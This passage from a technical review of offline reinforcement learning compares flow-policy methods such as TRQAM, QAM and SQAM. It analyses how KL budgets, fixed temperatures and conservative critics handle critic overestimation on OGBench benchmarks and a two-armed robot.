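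A budget for each decision also gives only a weak guarantee for a whole episode. Suppose the bad action were available at each of the 100 decisions in a full-length Robomimic episode. A policy that took it 3.7 per cent of the time would take it at least once in 98 per cent of such episodes, compared with 10 per cent for the base policy. Even with the smallest budget tested, 0.01, the policy could take it at least once in 56 per cent of them. TRQAM's stability on Robomimic must therefore depend partly on the critic's errors being less harmful than in this example, or on the robot being able to recover from mistakes.

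The budget also applies to an average over states. A policy with a divergence of 5 in a tenth of the states and none elsewhere meets a budget of 0.5. This flexibility is useful if the critic is accurate in those states, but a large critic error in a few states can also use up the budget.

### Other adaptive limits

Two earlier reinforcement learning methods, relative entropy policy search (REPS) and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), choose a temperature that meets a limit on KL divergence. TRQAM does the same for flow policies. Soft actor-critic instead adjusts its temperature to keep the policy's randomness near a target, which encourages exploration but does not keep the policy near a dataset.

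*ACTIVE* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic's update to offline learning. It maximises the critic's score while requiring the average log-probability of the recorded actions to stay above a target. If the average falls below the target, the weight on imitation rises. In tests on data from a simulated running robot, the average stayed near the target, and a slightly lower target gave better performance.

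ACTIVE's constraint measures divergence in the opposite direction from TRQAM's. It penalises a policy for dropping recorded actions, but hardly at all for adding new ones. Suppose a policy copies its base 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes an action that the base policy takes once in a million attempts. The KL divergence from the policy to the base, the direction TRQAM uses, is about 1.06 and rises as the action gets rarer. In ACTIVE's direction, it is only 0.11, however rare the action is. ACTIVE's limit is therefore better at preserving the variety of the recorded behaviour than at keeping the policy from rare actions that the critic overrates.

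ACTIVE also uses several value functions to reduce overestimation, and Chen and colleagues tested this change separately from the adaptive weight. The adaptive weight mainly improved results on simulated running and walking with poor-quality data. In the ant mazes, most of the improvement came from the extra value functions. Chen and colleagues also found the target likelihood hard to choose, because the log-probability that a good policy gives to the recorded actions depends heavily on the quality of those actions. The designer of an adaptive method still has to tune a number, whether a target likelihood or a KL budget.

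A fixed weight can work well in some designs. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, freeze the base flow and learn only which starting noise to give it. The base policy's noise follows a standard bell curve, and the learned policy chooses a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each direction. The divergence then has an exact formula:

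KL = ½ Σ(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²).

The flow is invertible, so the finished actions have the same divergence as the noise. The path KL equals the final KL, and the penalty has no sampling error.

Xia and Sun found that a fixed weight of λ = 1 worked well on all their OGBench tasks except the four-by-four puzzle. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 let the policy drift from the data and made training less stable. This is evidence that a fixed temperature can work with a critic learned by bootstrapping. But their method limits the policy to a single Gaussian over the noise, and its critic scores noise instead of actions. Xia and Sun also pick the best of four samples, which they say partly explains the method's tolerance to different settings. The result therefore does not show that QAM would work with one fixed β on the same tasks.

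The reference point for measuring divergence can matter as much as the limit. In *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*, Ha, Lee and Park (2026) object that a KL penalty suppresses good actions that are rare in the data, even if they are very close to common ones. If the base policy takes an action once in a million attempts, always taking it gives a KL divergence of 13.8, whether it differs from a common action by a millimetre or by the width of a table.

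In the method of Ha and colleagues, the base policy proposes an action and a second flow adjusts it. The penalty compares the adjusted action with a bell curve of standard deviation δ around the proposal, so shifting that curve by 2δ gives a divergence of 2, however rare the resulting action is. They prove that the ideal result is an exponential tilt of a blurred version of the base policy. Blurring raises the base probability of actions near the data, both good and bad. The method works best where the critic is accurate on small changes to familiar actions.

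## Results on the OGBench maze and manipulation tasks

Across 50 OGBench tasks, TRQAM succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts and QAM in 35 per cent. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to say how much of it comes from adapting the temperature, because Dong and colleagues ran QAM at temperatures that Li and Levine had tuned under different conditions. QAM had scored 44 per cent under those conditions.

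### Success rates by domain

Dong and colleagues ran every method with eight seeds on each task and measured success after the offline phase. All the methods started from the same imitation policy. Besides QAM and QAM-E, the comparison includes four methods that use the critic in other ways:

- DSRL learns which starting noise to give the base flow.
- IFQL draws several actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest score.
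- FQL trains a one-step policy to score highly while copying the flow's actions.
- CGQL-Linex learns a critic for unfinished actions and adds its gradient to the base velocity.

FQL averaged 28 per cent and CGQL-Linex 23 per cent. The table gives the success rates of the others, in per cent.

| Domain | TRQAM | QAM | QAM-E | DSRL | IFQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 89 | 62 | 86 | 53 | 29 |
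| Ant maze, giant | 41 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 84 | 64 | 60 | 53 | 93 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 36 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Scene | 79 | 64 | 63 | 80 | 36 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 100 | 15 | 89 | 100 | 64 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 99 | 1 | 54 | 61 | 42 |
| Two cubes | 81 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 9 |
| Three cubes | 50 | 19 | 11 | 34 | 24 |
| Four cubes | 19 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 68 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 35 |

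TRQAM averages 22 points more than DSRL, the next best method. However, IFQL, which does not train its policy on the critic, did better than TRQAM on all five tasks in the medium humanoid maze. DSRL did as well as TRQAM on the scene tasks and the smaller puzzle. QAM did about as well as TRQAM on the tasks with four cubes, where their averages differ by much less than the spread between seeds.

More than half of TRQAM's lead over QAM comes from the two puzzles. Without them, TRQAM averages 60 per cent and QAM 41 per cent.

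In the mazes, QAM's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In the large ant maze, it came within seven points of TRQAM on three of the five tasks but never succeeded on the fourth, where TRQAM reached 75 per cent. On the second task, it averaged 36 per cent with a standard deviation of 49, so nearly every run either solved the task or failed completely. In the medium humanoid maze, QAM scored 100 per cent on two tasks, beating TRQAM on both, but never succeeded on another.

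These failures may have a different cause from the collapse on Robomimic. Dong and colleagues do not report an exploding loss on OGBench, and a policy can score zero because it never learned the task. Their learning curves show TRQAM keeping its overall lead throughout the 500,000 steps of online training.

### QAM's scores in two papers

Li and Levine had tested the same six comparison methods on the same ten domains, with 12 seeds. In the table, "original" refers to their results and "rerun" to those of Dong and colleagues.

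| Method | Scene: original | Scene: rerun | 3 × 3 puzzle: original | 3 × 3 puzzle: rerun | All tasks: original | All tasks: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAM | 97 | 64 | 100 | 15 | 44 | 35 |
| QAM-E | 97 | 63 | 100 | 89 | 46 | 45 |
| DSRL | over 95 | 80 | 87 | 100 | 38 | 46 |
| IFQL | 84 | 36 | 100 | 64 | 34 | 35 |
| FQL | 78 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 36 | 28 |
| CGQL-Linex | 88 | 58 | 90 | 0 | 37 | 23 |

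Chance cannot explain differences of this size. QAM-E with a maximum edit of zero is the same method as QAM, and the tuned value was zero for the scene and two-cube tasks. The rerun therefore has two scores for the same method in each of those domains, and they differ by no more than a point.

The papers differ in at least seven ways.

| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation before critic training | none; the base policy trains alongside the critic | 300,000 steps |
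| Discount factor, manipulation and large ant maze | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Discount factor, humanoid mazes | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Recorded steps, giant ant maze | 1 million | 10 million |
| Recorded steps, three cubes | 3 million | 10 million |
| Recorded steps, 4 × 4 puzzle | 100 million | 10 million |
| Network width | 512 | 512, or 1,024 for the larger datasets |
| Rewards for scene and puzzles | sparse | not stated |
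| Tuning of comparison methods | two tasks per domain, four seeds | settings copied from the original |
| Tuning of TRQAM | | two tasks per domain, two seeds |

Dong and colleagues copied the settings because the original search was extensive, using about 32,000 GPU hours. They tuned only TRQAM for the new conditions, trying eight budgets in each domain.

For the scene tasks and the smaller puzzle, where QAM's score fell furthest, both papers used a million recorded steps and networks of the same width. The remaining explanations for the drop are the imitation phase, the discount factor and possibly the reward. The imitation phase is probably not the cause. Dong and colleagues trained QAM and QAM-E with and without it on one task in the medium humanoid maze, and the learning curves were similar, but TRQAM learned much faster with it.

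The reward may also differ between the two papers. Li and Levine used versions of the scene and puzzle tasks with "sparse" in their names, while Dong and colleagues list these tasks without that word. OGBench's standard reward subtracts one point per step for each unfinished part of the task, such as each wrong button in a puzzle. The sparse version subtracts only one point per step until the whole task is complete.

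Some of QAM's fall on the scene tasks has nothing to do with temperature. QAM originally averaged 97 per cent over the five tasks, so it must have succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts at each one. In the rerun, no method exceeded 8 per cent on the fifth scene task, and TRQAM averaged zero. That task accounts for about half of QAM's fall in the domain, and adapting the temperature did not help.

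### Whether the copied temperatures were too high

A higher discount factor makes a fixed β act more strongly. In the earlier example from the large ant maze, where one action reaches the goal a step sooner than another, QAM's β of 10 multiplied the odds of the quicker action by about 430. With the original discount factor of 0.99, the same β would multiply them by about 39. If the reward for the smaller puzzle also changed, the effect there could be even larger, since up to nine buttons can be wrong at once.

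The rerun contains indirect evidence that the copied values of β were too high. QAM and QAM-E have different values in five domains, and the method with the lower value did better in all five.

| Domain | Lower β | Success | Higher β | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 1 (QAM-E) | 86 | 10 (QAM) | 62 |
| Ant maze, giant | 3 (QAM) | 29 | 10 (QAM-E) | 6 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 1 (QAM-E) | 89 | 3 (QAM) | 15 |
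| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 0.1 (QAM-E) | 54 | 30 (QAM) | 1 |
| Four cubes | 1 (QAM) | 18 | 3 (QAM-E) | 9 |

QAM-E also edits its actions, which may explain much of its advantage on the puzzles. But the edits alone cannot explain the pattern, because QAM-E did worse than QAM in the two domains where QAM-E had the higher β. In the original results, the two methods were level on the smaller puzzle and only two points apart in the large ant maze.

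There are only five comparisons, and other results fit less well. The discount factor also rose in the humanoid mazes, where routes are longer and the effect on values should be greater, yet QAM's success rate in the medium maze fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. IFQL uses only the ranking of the critic's scores, so a change in their scale should not affect its choices, but its success rate on the smaller puzzle still fell from 100 to 64 per cent.

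The larger puzzle is a special case because the rerun reused β = 30, at which QAM had already scored zero in the original tests. This domain accounts for almost a third of TRQAM's lead over QAM. With the same settings as before, DSRL rose from 0 to 61 per cent and IFQL from 0 to 42 per cent, so the rerun's conditions also suited the puzzle much better.

One rough way to estimate how much of the lead might survive retuning is to take the higher of QAM's two scores in each domain. This favours QAM and raises its average to 49 per cent, and the same procedure gives 50 per cent for QAM-E. TRQAM is still 18 points ahead, so the copied settings probably don't explain its whole advantage. More than half of the remaining lead over QAM comes from the larger puzzle, where no one has tuned β under the new conditions.

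Dong and colleagues tested more directly whether adaptation matters, on one three-cube task and one in the medium humanoid maze. They compared QAM, TRQAM and QAM with an external KL penalty. Both adaptive methods did substantially better than QAM, and Dong and colleagues conclude that adaptation is necessary. But the external penalty acts like a reduction in β and can never raise β above its starting value. If the penalised version started from QAM's β of 3, its success suggests that 3 was too high for these tasks, and a lower constant value might have worked as well.

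The experiments therefore support only the claim that a β tuned for one discount factor and reward can fail when either changes, whereas a KL budget adjusts to the new scale of the critic's scores. This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that every fixed β would do worse than TRQAM on these tasks. Testing that would require running QAM at several values of β under the new conditions.

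### How much restraint each task needs

Dong and colleagues tried divergence budgets from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5, on one task per domain with eight seeds. Choosing the best of three or four actions from the base policy gives a divergence of about 0.5, and choosing the best of 150 gives about 4. Success changed smoothly with the budget. Small budgets worked best in both humanoid mazes and on all three groups of cube tasks, while on the four-by-four puzzle success rose with every increase in the budget.

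The final budget during offline training was 0.5 for six of the ten domains, 1 for the large ant maze and the four-cube domain, 2 for the smaller puzzle and 4 for the larger one. Since 0.5 was the lowest budget tried and 4 the highest, the best values for several domains may lie outside the range. On two of the three Robomimic tasks, where the search included lower budgets, the best budget was 0.1.

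To test how much this tuning mattered, Dong and colleagues also ran every task with a budget of 0.5. Average success fell only from 68 to 63 per cent, still 17 points above DSRL. Most of the loss came from the four-by-four puzzle, where success fell from 99 to 62 per cent. Success fell from 19 to 14 per cent on the four-cube task and from 100 to 97 per cent on the smaller puzzle, and did not change in the large ant maze.

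This result partly addresses the objection about tuning, because TRQAM did well with a single setting while its competitors used a separate setting for each domain. The choice of 0.5 was still partly tuned, since the sweeps had already shown that it worked well. The comparison also lacks a test of QAM with one β for every domain.

Dong and colleagues say the larger puzzle needs a loose budget because it has many more states. A more direct explanation is that the base policy rarely takes a useful action. The base policy imitates the random button presses in the data. If it is equally likely to head for any of the 16 buttons and only one is useful, a policy that always chooses the useful button has a divergence from it of log 16, or 2.8. With a budget of 0.5, the optimised policy can choose that button at most 41 per cent of the time.

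With nine buttons, the same calculation gives a divergence of 2.2 and a limit of 52 per cent. The true limits are less severe because the arm makes several decisions on its way to a button, and several buttons may be useful at once. Still, the calculation shows how a budget that protects the policy from a bad critic can also prevent it from improving when the critic is accurate. This puzzle was also the only one for which Xia and Sun's method, which uses a fixed penalty weight, needed a different setting.

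Results depend on how quickly λ responds as well as on the budget. Making λ respond ten times faster lowered the average success rate on one task per domain from 73 to 62 per cent, and success in the giant ant maze fell from 48 to 4 per cent. Smoothing the KL estimate much more heavily or not at all had little effect, with an average of 70 per cent in both cases.

### Loosening the budget for online practice

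A budget that suits offline training can be too small for online training. Smaller budgets slowed online improvement across the sweep, especially in the giant ant maze. On one task in that maze, Dong and colleagues compared three schedules, all with an offline budget of 0.5. Progress was slow when the budget stayed at 0.5 online. Raising it to 3 quickly brought the success rate to about 98 per cent, while raising it to 4 made results vary much more between seeds.

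A larger move is less dangerous online because the critic can learn from the actions it overrates, and the move also adds data missing from the original dataset. With a budget of 4, some runs may have moved too far for online training to correct the critic's errors in time, but Dong and colleagues did not measure the critic's accuracy in these runs.

The evidence comes from a single task, which Dong and colleagues had also used to choose the schedule. A designer using QAM could similarly raise β when practice begins, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

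### Training with fewer critics

If critic errors cause QAM's failures, making the critic worse should hurt QAM more than TRQAM. Dong and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of critic networks from ten to two. Each network starts from different random weights, so averaging more of them cancels more of their errors. On one task per domain, QAM's average fell from 37 to 30 per cent and TRQAM's from 73 to 69 per cent. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that limiting divergence reduces the effect of critic errors.

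The difference between the two falls is small compared with the spread across seeds. The estimates below are based on the reported standard deviations and assume that the seeds are independent.

| | Fall in success (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| QAM | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| TRQAM | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference between the falls | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Both methods almost certainly got worse. QAM declined more, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. By comparison, just changing how the KL estimate is smoothed lowered TRQAM's average by 2.5 points.

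The difference also depends on two mazes. In the large ant maze, QAM fell from 96 per cent to 74 per cent, the latter with a standard deviation of 37. Two nearly complete failures among eight runs would produce about that average and spread. In the medium humanoid maze, QAM fell from 33 to 13 per cent, with standard deviations of 34 and 24. On the three-cube task, TRQAM lost 18 points and QAM lost 10.

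Many of the tasks could not reveal a difference in sensitivity because scores were already near the minimum or maximum. With ten critics, QAM scored 6 per cent or less on four of the ten tasks, so its score could hardly fall further. TRQAM scored 100 per cent on three tasks with either number of critics. The test is therefore weak evidence both for and against a difference.

The number of critics affects how cautious the training target is, as well as the size of the errors. Outside the humanoid mazes, the target is the critics' average estimate minus half the standard deviation between them, so it is more cautious when they disagree. Two networks give a much less reliable measure of disagreement than ten. If the networks' errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the program uses the ordinary standard deviation of the estimates, the average deduction falls from 0.46σ with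 ten networks to 0.28σ with two. The test with two networks therefore has both noisier estimates and a less cautious target. Errors that all the networks share, such as those from missing data, may hardly change with the number of networks.

TRQAM with two critics still scored 32 points more than QAM with ten. Dong and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it also implies that the errors removed by adding critics explain little of the gap between the methods. A better test would retune β for each condition and add errors of known size to the critic, or at least compare the critic's estimates with actual returns.

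### Other methods with a fixed weight

The choice of methods to compare against also affects how strong the maze results look. Li and Levine tested 13 earlier or newly designed methods, and Dong and colleagues kept four of them. Three of those they left out, ReBRAC, QSM and DAC, did well in the mazes with a fixed weight on imitation. ReBRAC trains a simple policy that outputs a single action with some added noise. QSM and DAC use the critic's gradient at unfinished actions to train diffusion policies, which also turn noise into actions over several steps.

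| Method | Ant maze, large | Ant maze, giant | Humanoid maze, medium | Two cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRQAM | 89 | 41 | 84 | 81 |
| ReBRAC | 94 | 57 | about 70 | 9 |
| QSM | 90 | 24 | 82 | 33 |
| DAC | 88 | 16 | 83 | 35 |

The settings differ, so the table does not rank the methods. But in the giant maze, ReBRAC scored 57 per cent with a tenth as much data as TRQAM, which scored 41 per cent with the same discount factor. A fixed weight can therefore work well in the mazes. The case for TRQAM is stronger in manipulation, where imitating the data requires a more flexible policy and all three methods did poorly with two cubes.

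*Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a newer flow method, also uses a fixed weight. It trains a second value function on unfinished actions to predict the critic's score for the action that the current policy would produce from that point. The policy then learns to follow the ordinary imitation velocity plus a constant times this function's gradient. Like QAM, Q-Flow avoids differentiating through the sampling steps, but it needs no backward equation.

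In tests on points in the plane, Doo and colleagues found that differentiating through the whole flow reproduced the data well under strong imitation but became unstable when they weakened the imitation. FQL was more stable, but its one-step policy could not reproduce the shape of the data. Q-Flow moved towards high-value points while keeping to that shape.

On OGBench, Doo and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.6 percentage points over the best earlier methods, with gains of 31 points in the giant ant maze and 23 in the medium humanoid maze. These gains do not establish which method is better, because they are measured against a different set of results and Dong and colleagues did not include Q-Flow in their comparison. They add to the evidence that a policy can follow a bootstrapped critic at a fixed strength in long mazes without collapsing.

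## Correcting the critic instead of restraining the policy

A KL budget limits how far a policy can follow a wrong critic, but it doesn't correct the critic. The alternative is to change the training so that the critic gives lower scores to actions it would otherwise overrate. Some methods change the training targets, and others push down particular scores.

### Pessimism from an ensemble

QAM and TRQAM already include one such correction, the cautious training target mentioned earlier:

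r + γ(mean − ρ × spread),

where the mean and the spread are those of the ten critic networks' estimates of Q(s′,a′), and ρ is usually 0.5. Networks with different starting weights tend to disagree most about unfamiliar actions, so those actions get the largest deduction. The formula that Li and Levine print for the spread divides by the number of networks outside the square root. Taken literally, that would cut the deduction to about a third of what an ordinary standard deviation gives, but it is probably a misprint.

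The deduction applies to the next action in the target. In the three-action example at β = 10, the policy chose the overrated action C 86 per cent of the time, and the critic's average score was 0.75 when the true average was 0.24. If the networks' estimates of C have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average in the target falls to 0.49, which removes about half the error passed back to earlier steps. But C's own score in this state remains 0.8, so the policy still chooses it 86 per cent of the time. If all ten networks overrate C by the same amount, there is no deduction.

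Dong and colleagues list the ten critics and ρ = 0.5 among the settings that most of their methods share, so QAM seems to have collapsed on Robomimic while using this correction.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) acts on the current action instead. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its loss as

α(E_π[Q] − E_data[Q]) + temporal-difference loss.

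The first term lowers the critic's scores for the policy's actions and raises them for recorded ones. Its effect is easy to calculate for a critic with a separate entry for every action. Let μ(a) be an action's frequency in the data and y(a) its training target. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

α(π(a) − μ(a)) + 2μ(a)(Q(a) − y(a)) = 0,

and therefore

Q(a) = y(a) − (α/2)(π(a)/μ(a) − 1).

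The deduction for an action grows with the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability in the data. Its average over the policy's actions is (α/2)(Σₐ π(a)²/μ(a) − 1), which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data (as defined earlier, with the factor of ½). A conservative critic therefore builds into the scores much the same penalty that other methods put in the policy's objective, so correcting the critic and restraining the policy are not sharply distinct.

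The deduction can be very effective against rare mistakes. Take the earlier state with one bad action in a thousand, which the critic rates 0.5 while rating everything else 0. At β = 20, the tilted policy chose the bad action 96 per cent of the time. Suppose the targets contain the same errors, the action appears in the data at its base frequency, and α = 0.3. Once the policy and the critic settle, the policy chooses the bad action about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the deduction doesn't depend on whether the target is right, so a good action that is equally rare gets the same deduction.

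CQL also changes scores that were accurate. If the policy takes a recorded action less often than it appears in the data, the action's score ends up above its target, by as much as α/2. For actions that never appear in the data, no temporal-difference term opposes CQL's downward push, so their scores fall without limit if the scores are stored in a table.

### Flow Actor-Critic

Chae and colleagues try to leave the familiar actions alone. Their method needs to know how likely each action is in the data, and a flow model can estimate this. Running the flow backwards turns an action a into the noise z that produces it. The change in density depends on how much the flow spreads nearby points apart on the way:

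log p(a) = log p₀(z) − ∫ div v dt,

where p₀ is the density of the noise and div v is the divergence of the velocity field, the rate at which it spreads points. The method then gives each action a weight

w(a) = max(0, 1 − p(a)/p_min)

and adds α E_π[w(a)Q(a)] to the critic's loss. Actions with a density above the threshold p_min get no penalty, and the penalty grows as the density falls towards zero. For some tasks p_min is the lowest density of any action in the dataset, which means that one very odd recording could switch off most of the penalty. For others it is the density of the recorded action in the same training sample.

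Flow Actor-Critic trains a one-step policy and also penalises it for moving away from the imitation flow. Without the critic penalty, the method is the same as FQL. Across the 50 OGBench tasks with ordinary state inputs, FQL averaged 44 per cent success and Flow Actor-Critic 60 per cent. The three-by-three puzzle, where success rose from 30 to 100 per cent, accounts for about two-fifths of the gain.

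A more direct test of over-optimisation sampled 1, 10, 30 or 50 actions from each trained policy and took the one its critic scored highest. As the number of samples grew, FQL's performance fell substantially while Flow Actor-Critic's stayed about the same, as one would expect if its critic overrated fewer actions.

The policy still needed restraint after the critic was corrected. On one task in the three-by-three puzzle, Chae and colleagues varied both the critic penalty and the weight on imitation. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered when the imitation weight was 1 or more, but success depended heavily on it when the weight was 0.3. During online practice, the method also improved less on a set of dexterous-hand tasks with sparse data than on other tasks. Chae and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged useful exploration.

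### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) computes the critic's targets without using the policy's actions. It trains a second network, V(s), to predict a high value among the recorded actions in a state. The loss for V is the squared error (Q(s,a) − V(s))², multiplied by κ when V(s) is below Q(s,a) and by 1 − κ when it is above. The critic's target is r + γV(s′).

Suppose the data for the three-action state contain A twice as often as B and never contain C. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5, so the average score over the data is 0.30. With κ = 0.9, V settles at 0.45, close to the score of the better recorded action. C's inflated score of 0.8 never enters a target, so bootstrapping cannot spread it.

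However, a policy that follows the critic's gradient still uses the critic at C. IQL does not train the critic there, so the slope depends on how the network generalises from A and B. Whether this matters depends on how far the policy moves from the recorded actions.

### SQAM's shorter route from the critic to the policy

Q-learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching (SQAM), which Dong, Yoon and colleagues published in October 2026, changes both the policy update and the critic. The change to the policy update came first, to save computing time.

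In QAM and TRQAM, the program multiplies the critic's gradient by a Jacobian of the base flow at every step. Dong, Yoon and colleagues found that the velocity's Jacobian is nearly diagonal when averaged over a batch of states. If it were exactly a number c_t times the identity, the backward equation would become

dg/dt = (1/t − 2c_t)g,

with the solution

g_t = t exp(2∫ₜ¹ c_s ds) g₁.

They also drop the exponential and use g_t = t∇Q(a). In their timing tests, the exact calculation made each update take about 50% longer. Averaging can hide off-diagonal terms that cancel between states, so they also compared the two gradients directly. The gradients pointed in broadly the same direction throughout, but the angle between them was larger in the manipulation tasks than in the mazes.

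The simplification changes the optimum. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the recorded actions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gradient at the finished action was 5. The simplified rule corrects the velocity by 5(1 − t), and solving the flow equation gives the new centre.

| Standard deviation of the base policy | Shift with the exact equation | Shift with the simplified rule |
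|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 standard deviation | 4.3 standard deviations |
| 1 | 5 standard deviations | 3.1 standard deviations |

The exact equation greatly weakens the push in directions where the base policy varies little, which are also the directions where the data provide the least information about the critic's slope. The simplified rule lacks this protection, and a KL budget does not restore it because it limits only the total movement. If an action had one coordinate in which the base policy varied little and another in which it varied more, with equal slopes in both, the narrower coordinate would account for 4 per cent of the divergence under the exact equation and 66 per cent under the simplified rule. This difference may be why SQAM depends more on an accurate critic than TRQAM does.

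Without a change to the critic, SQAM did poorly on the three- and four-cube tasks. Dong, Yoon and colleagues therefore added

c·(Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, dataset action))

to the critic's loss, usually with c = 0.3. They distinguish this value penalty from CQL because it reuses the action already drawn for the policy update, instead of drawing more samples. On average, though, it is the same expression as the CQL penalty above.

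### Gains and losses on OGBench

SQAM averaged 75 per cent on the 50 tasks, compared with 68 per cent for TRQAM. Dong, Yoon and colleagues reused TRQAM's scores from the earlier runs and kept nearly all of its KL budgets.

| Domain | TRQAM | SQAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 89 | 91 | +2 |
| Ant maze, giant | 41 | 62 | +21 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 84 | 94 | +10 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 36 | 54 | +18 |
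| Scene | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 99 | 85 | −14 |
| Two cubes | 81 | 58 | −23 |
| Three cubes | 50 | 72 | +22 |
| Four cubes | 19 | 54 | +35 |

The value penalty explains only part of the improvement in this table. Raising c from 0 to 0.3 greatly improved success with three and four cubes but made little difference in most other domains, including the mazes. Most of the improvement in the mazes probably comes from the new policy update, which also trains on different points because it mixes each finished action with fresh noise instead of using the noisy path that produced the action.

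The value penalty did not cause the loss with two cubes, because Dong, Yoon and colleagues switched it off there after finding that c = 0.3 lowered offline success. On the hardest of the five two-cube tasks, success fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The four-by-four puzzle did use the penalty, so either change could have caused its decline. Results on the puzzle also became less reliable. On one task, average success fell from 99 to 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30 between seeds.

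### Which correction helped with the cubes

Dong, Yoon and colleagues compared the value penalty with three other ways of training SQAM's critic, keeping the policy update the same. They used one three-cube task and one four-cube task, with eight seeds per setting and the best coefficient for each method.

The value penalty did best on both tasks. With four cubes, the second-best method was a penalty on the squared length of the critic's gradient at the policy's action. The two penalties are closely related because the difference in value between nearby actions is roughly the gradient times the distance between them. An IQL-style critic, trained only on recorded actions, hardly helped. The ReBRAC correction, which subtracts from the training target the squared distance between the policy's next action and the recorded one, hardly helped either.

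The two successful methods both change the critic at the action where the policy update uses the critic's gradient. IQL never trains the critic at that action, and ReBRAC's correction reaches it only through the targets of other steps. This plausibly explains why only these two methods succeeded, though it partly reflects SQAM's direct use of the gradient. In most of the ten domains, the IQL-style critic did worse than the uncorrected one. The gradient penalty helped in some domains, but at its highest setting it did harm in several.

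### Combining and separating the two remedies

Dong, Yoon and colleagues tested whether a better critic helps when the policy already has a KL budget. They switched the value penalty on and off in both TRQAM and SQAM, running four seeds of the same two cube tasks.

| Gain from the value penalty (percentage points) | Three cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|
| TRQAM | 18 | 23 |
| SQAM | 48.5 | 78 |

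TRQAM's gains are the clearest evidence for correcting the critic, because the policy update and the budget stayed the same. They also match the earlier result that loosening TRQAM's budget did not help with cubes, which means too much restraint was not holding the policy back.

The reverse experiment kept the value penalty wherever SQAM normally used it but replaced the KL budget with a constant λ. Dong, Yoon and colleagues tried λ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on one task from each domain, with eight seeds. λ = 0.1 was best in the giant ant maze but failed on the three-by-three puzzle. λ = 10 was best on that puzzle but failed in the large ant maze. The best inverse temperature β therefore ranged from 10 down to 0.1.

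Correcting the critic did not produce a temperature that works for every task. The puzzle's best λ, for example, was the highest tried, which suggests strong restraint, yet its KL budget of 2 is one of the loosest. These are compatible if the critic's scores are widely spread, because even a small β then moves the policy a long way. The value penalty lowers some scores relative to others but does not put every task on the same scale.

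A constant λ is still a form of restraint, so this experiment does not test a corrected critic on its own. It also does not show that adaptation is necessary within a single task, where a well-chosen constant may do just as well.

### SQAM on a two-armed robot

Dong, Yoon and colleagues also used SQAM to fine-tune RLDX-1, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot had two arms and two 20-joint hands. It flipped a plastic bag, put a straw in a cup, and put fruit in a pot and closed the lid. Each action specified 54 joint positions for each of 16 successive steps, or 864 numbers.

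For each task, the model first imitated 50 demonstrations and then made 30 attempts of its own. SQAM trained offline on both datasets for 15,000 steps, then for another 10,000 steps while the robot practised. The final tests used 30 new attempts per task.

| Successes out of 30 | Plastic bag | Straw | Fruit and lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| SQAM, offline | 20 | 13 | 8 |
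| SQAM, after online practice | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| EXPO-FT, after online practice | 15 | 0 | 3 |

After practice, SQAM beat imitation by two to three standard errors on each task. The offline gains on individual tasks are less certain, at under two standard errors each, but over all 90 attempts success rose from 29 to 46 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. These estimates account for variation between attempts but not between training runs.

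EXPO-FT keeps the pretrained policy fixed and learns small edits to its actions. It usually includes human corrections and continued training of the base policy, but Dong, Yoon and colleagues left out both to keep the comparison equal, so its results in their comparison are a weak guide to how well it can perform.

SQAM used a KL budget of 0.5 and a value penalty with c = 0.01 throughout. No run removed either one, so the robot results support the combination but don't show which part mattered.

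### A fixed temperature across a fleet of robots

The fleet study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to relying on the critic. They used QAM's policy update for their 16 robots with λ fixed at 2 (β = 0.5), and they report no other values. Their critic does have one adaptive parameter, τ, which sets how optimistic the training targets are. Li and Levine use the same symbol for the inverse temperature.

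The critic resembles IQL's, except that V predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number. When the distribution is wide, the program uses a lower point on it as the target. Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary IQL, keeping everything else the same.

| Average score over eight tasks | Offline | After online practice |
|---|---|---|
| IQL critic | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distributional critic | 0.88 | 0.95 |

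Most of the gain came on long tasks such as making tea, where the average after online practice rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The policy update and the temperature were identical, so the better critic produced the gain, although both versions learned only from recorded actions. Replacing the adaptive setting with its average value lowered the offline score from 0.88 to 0.84, the same drop as going back to IQL.

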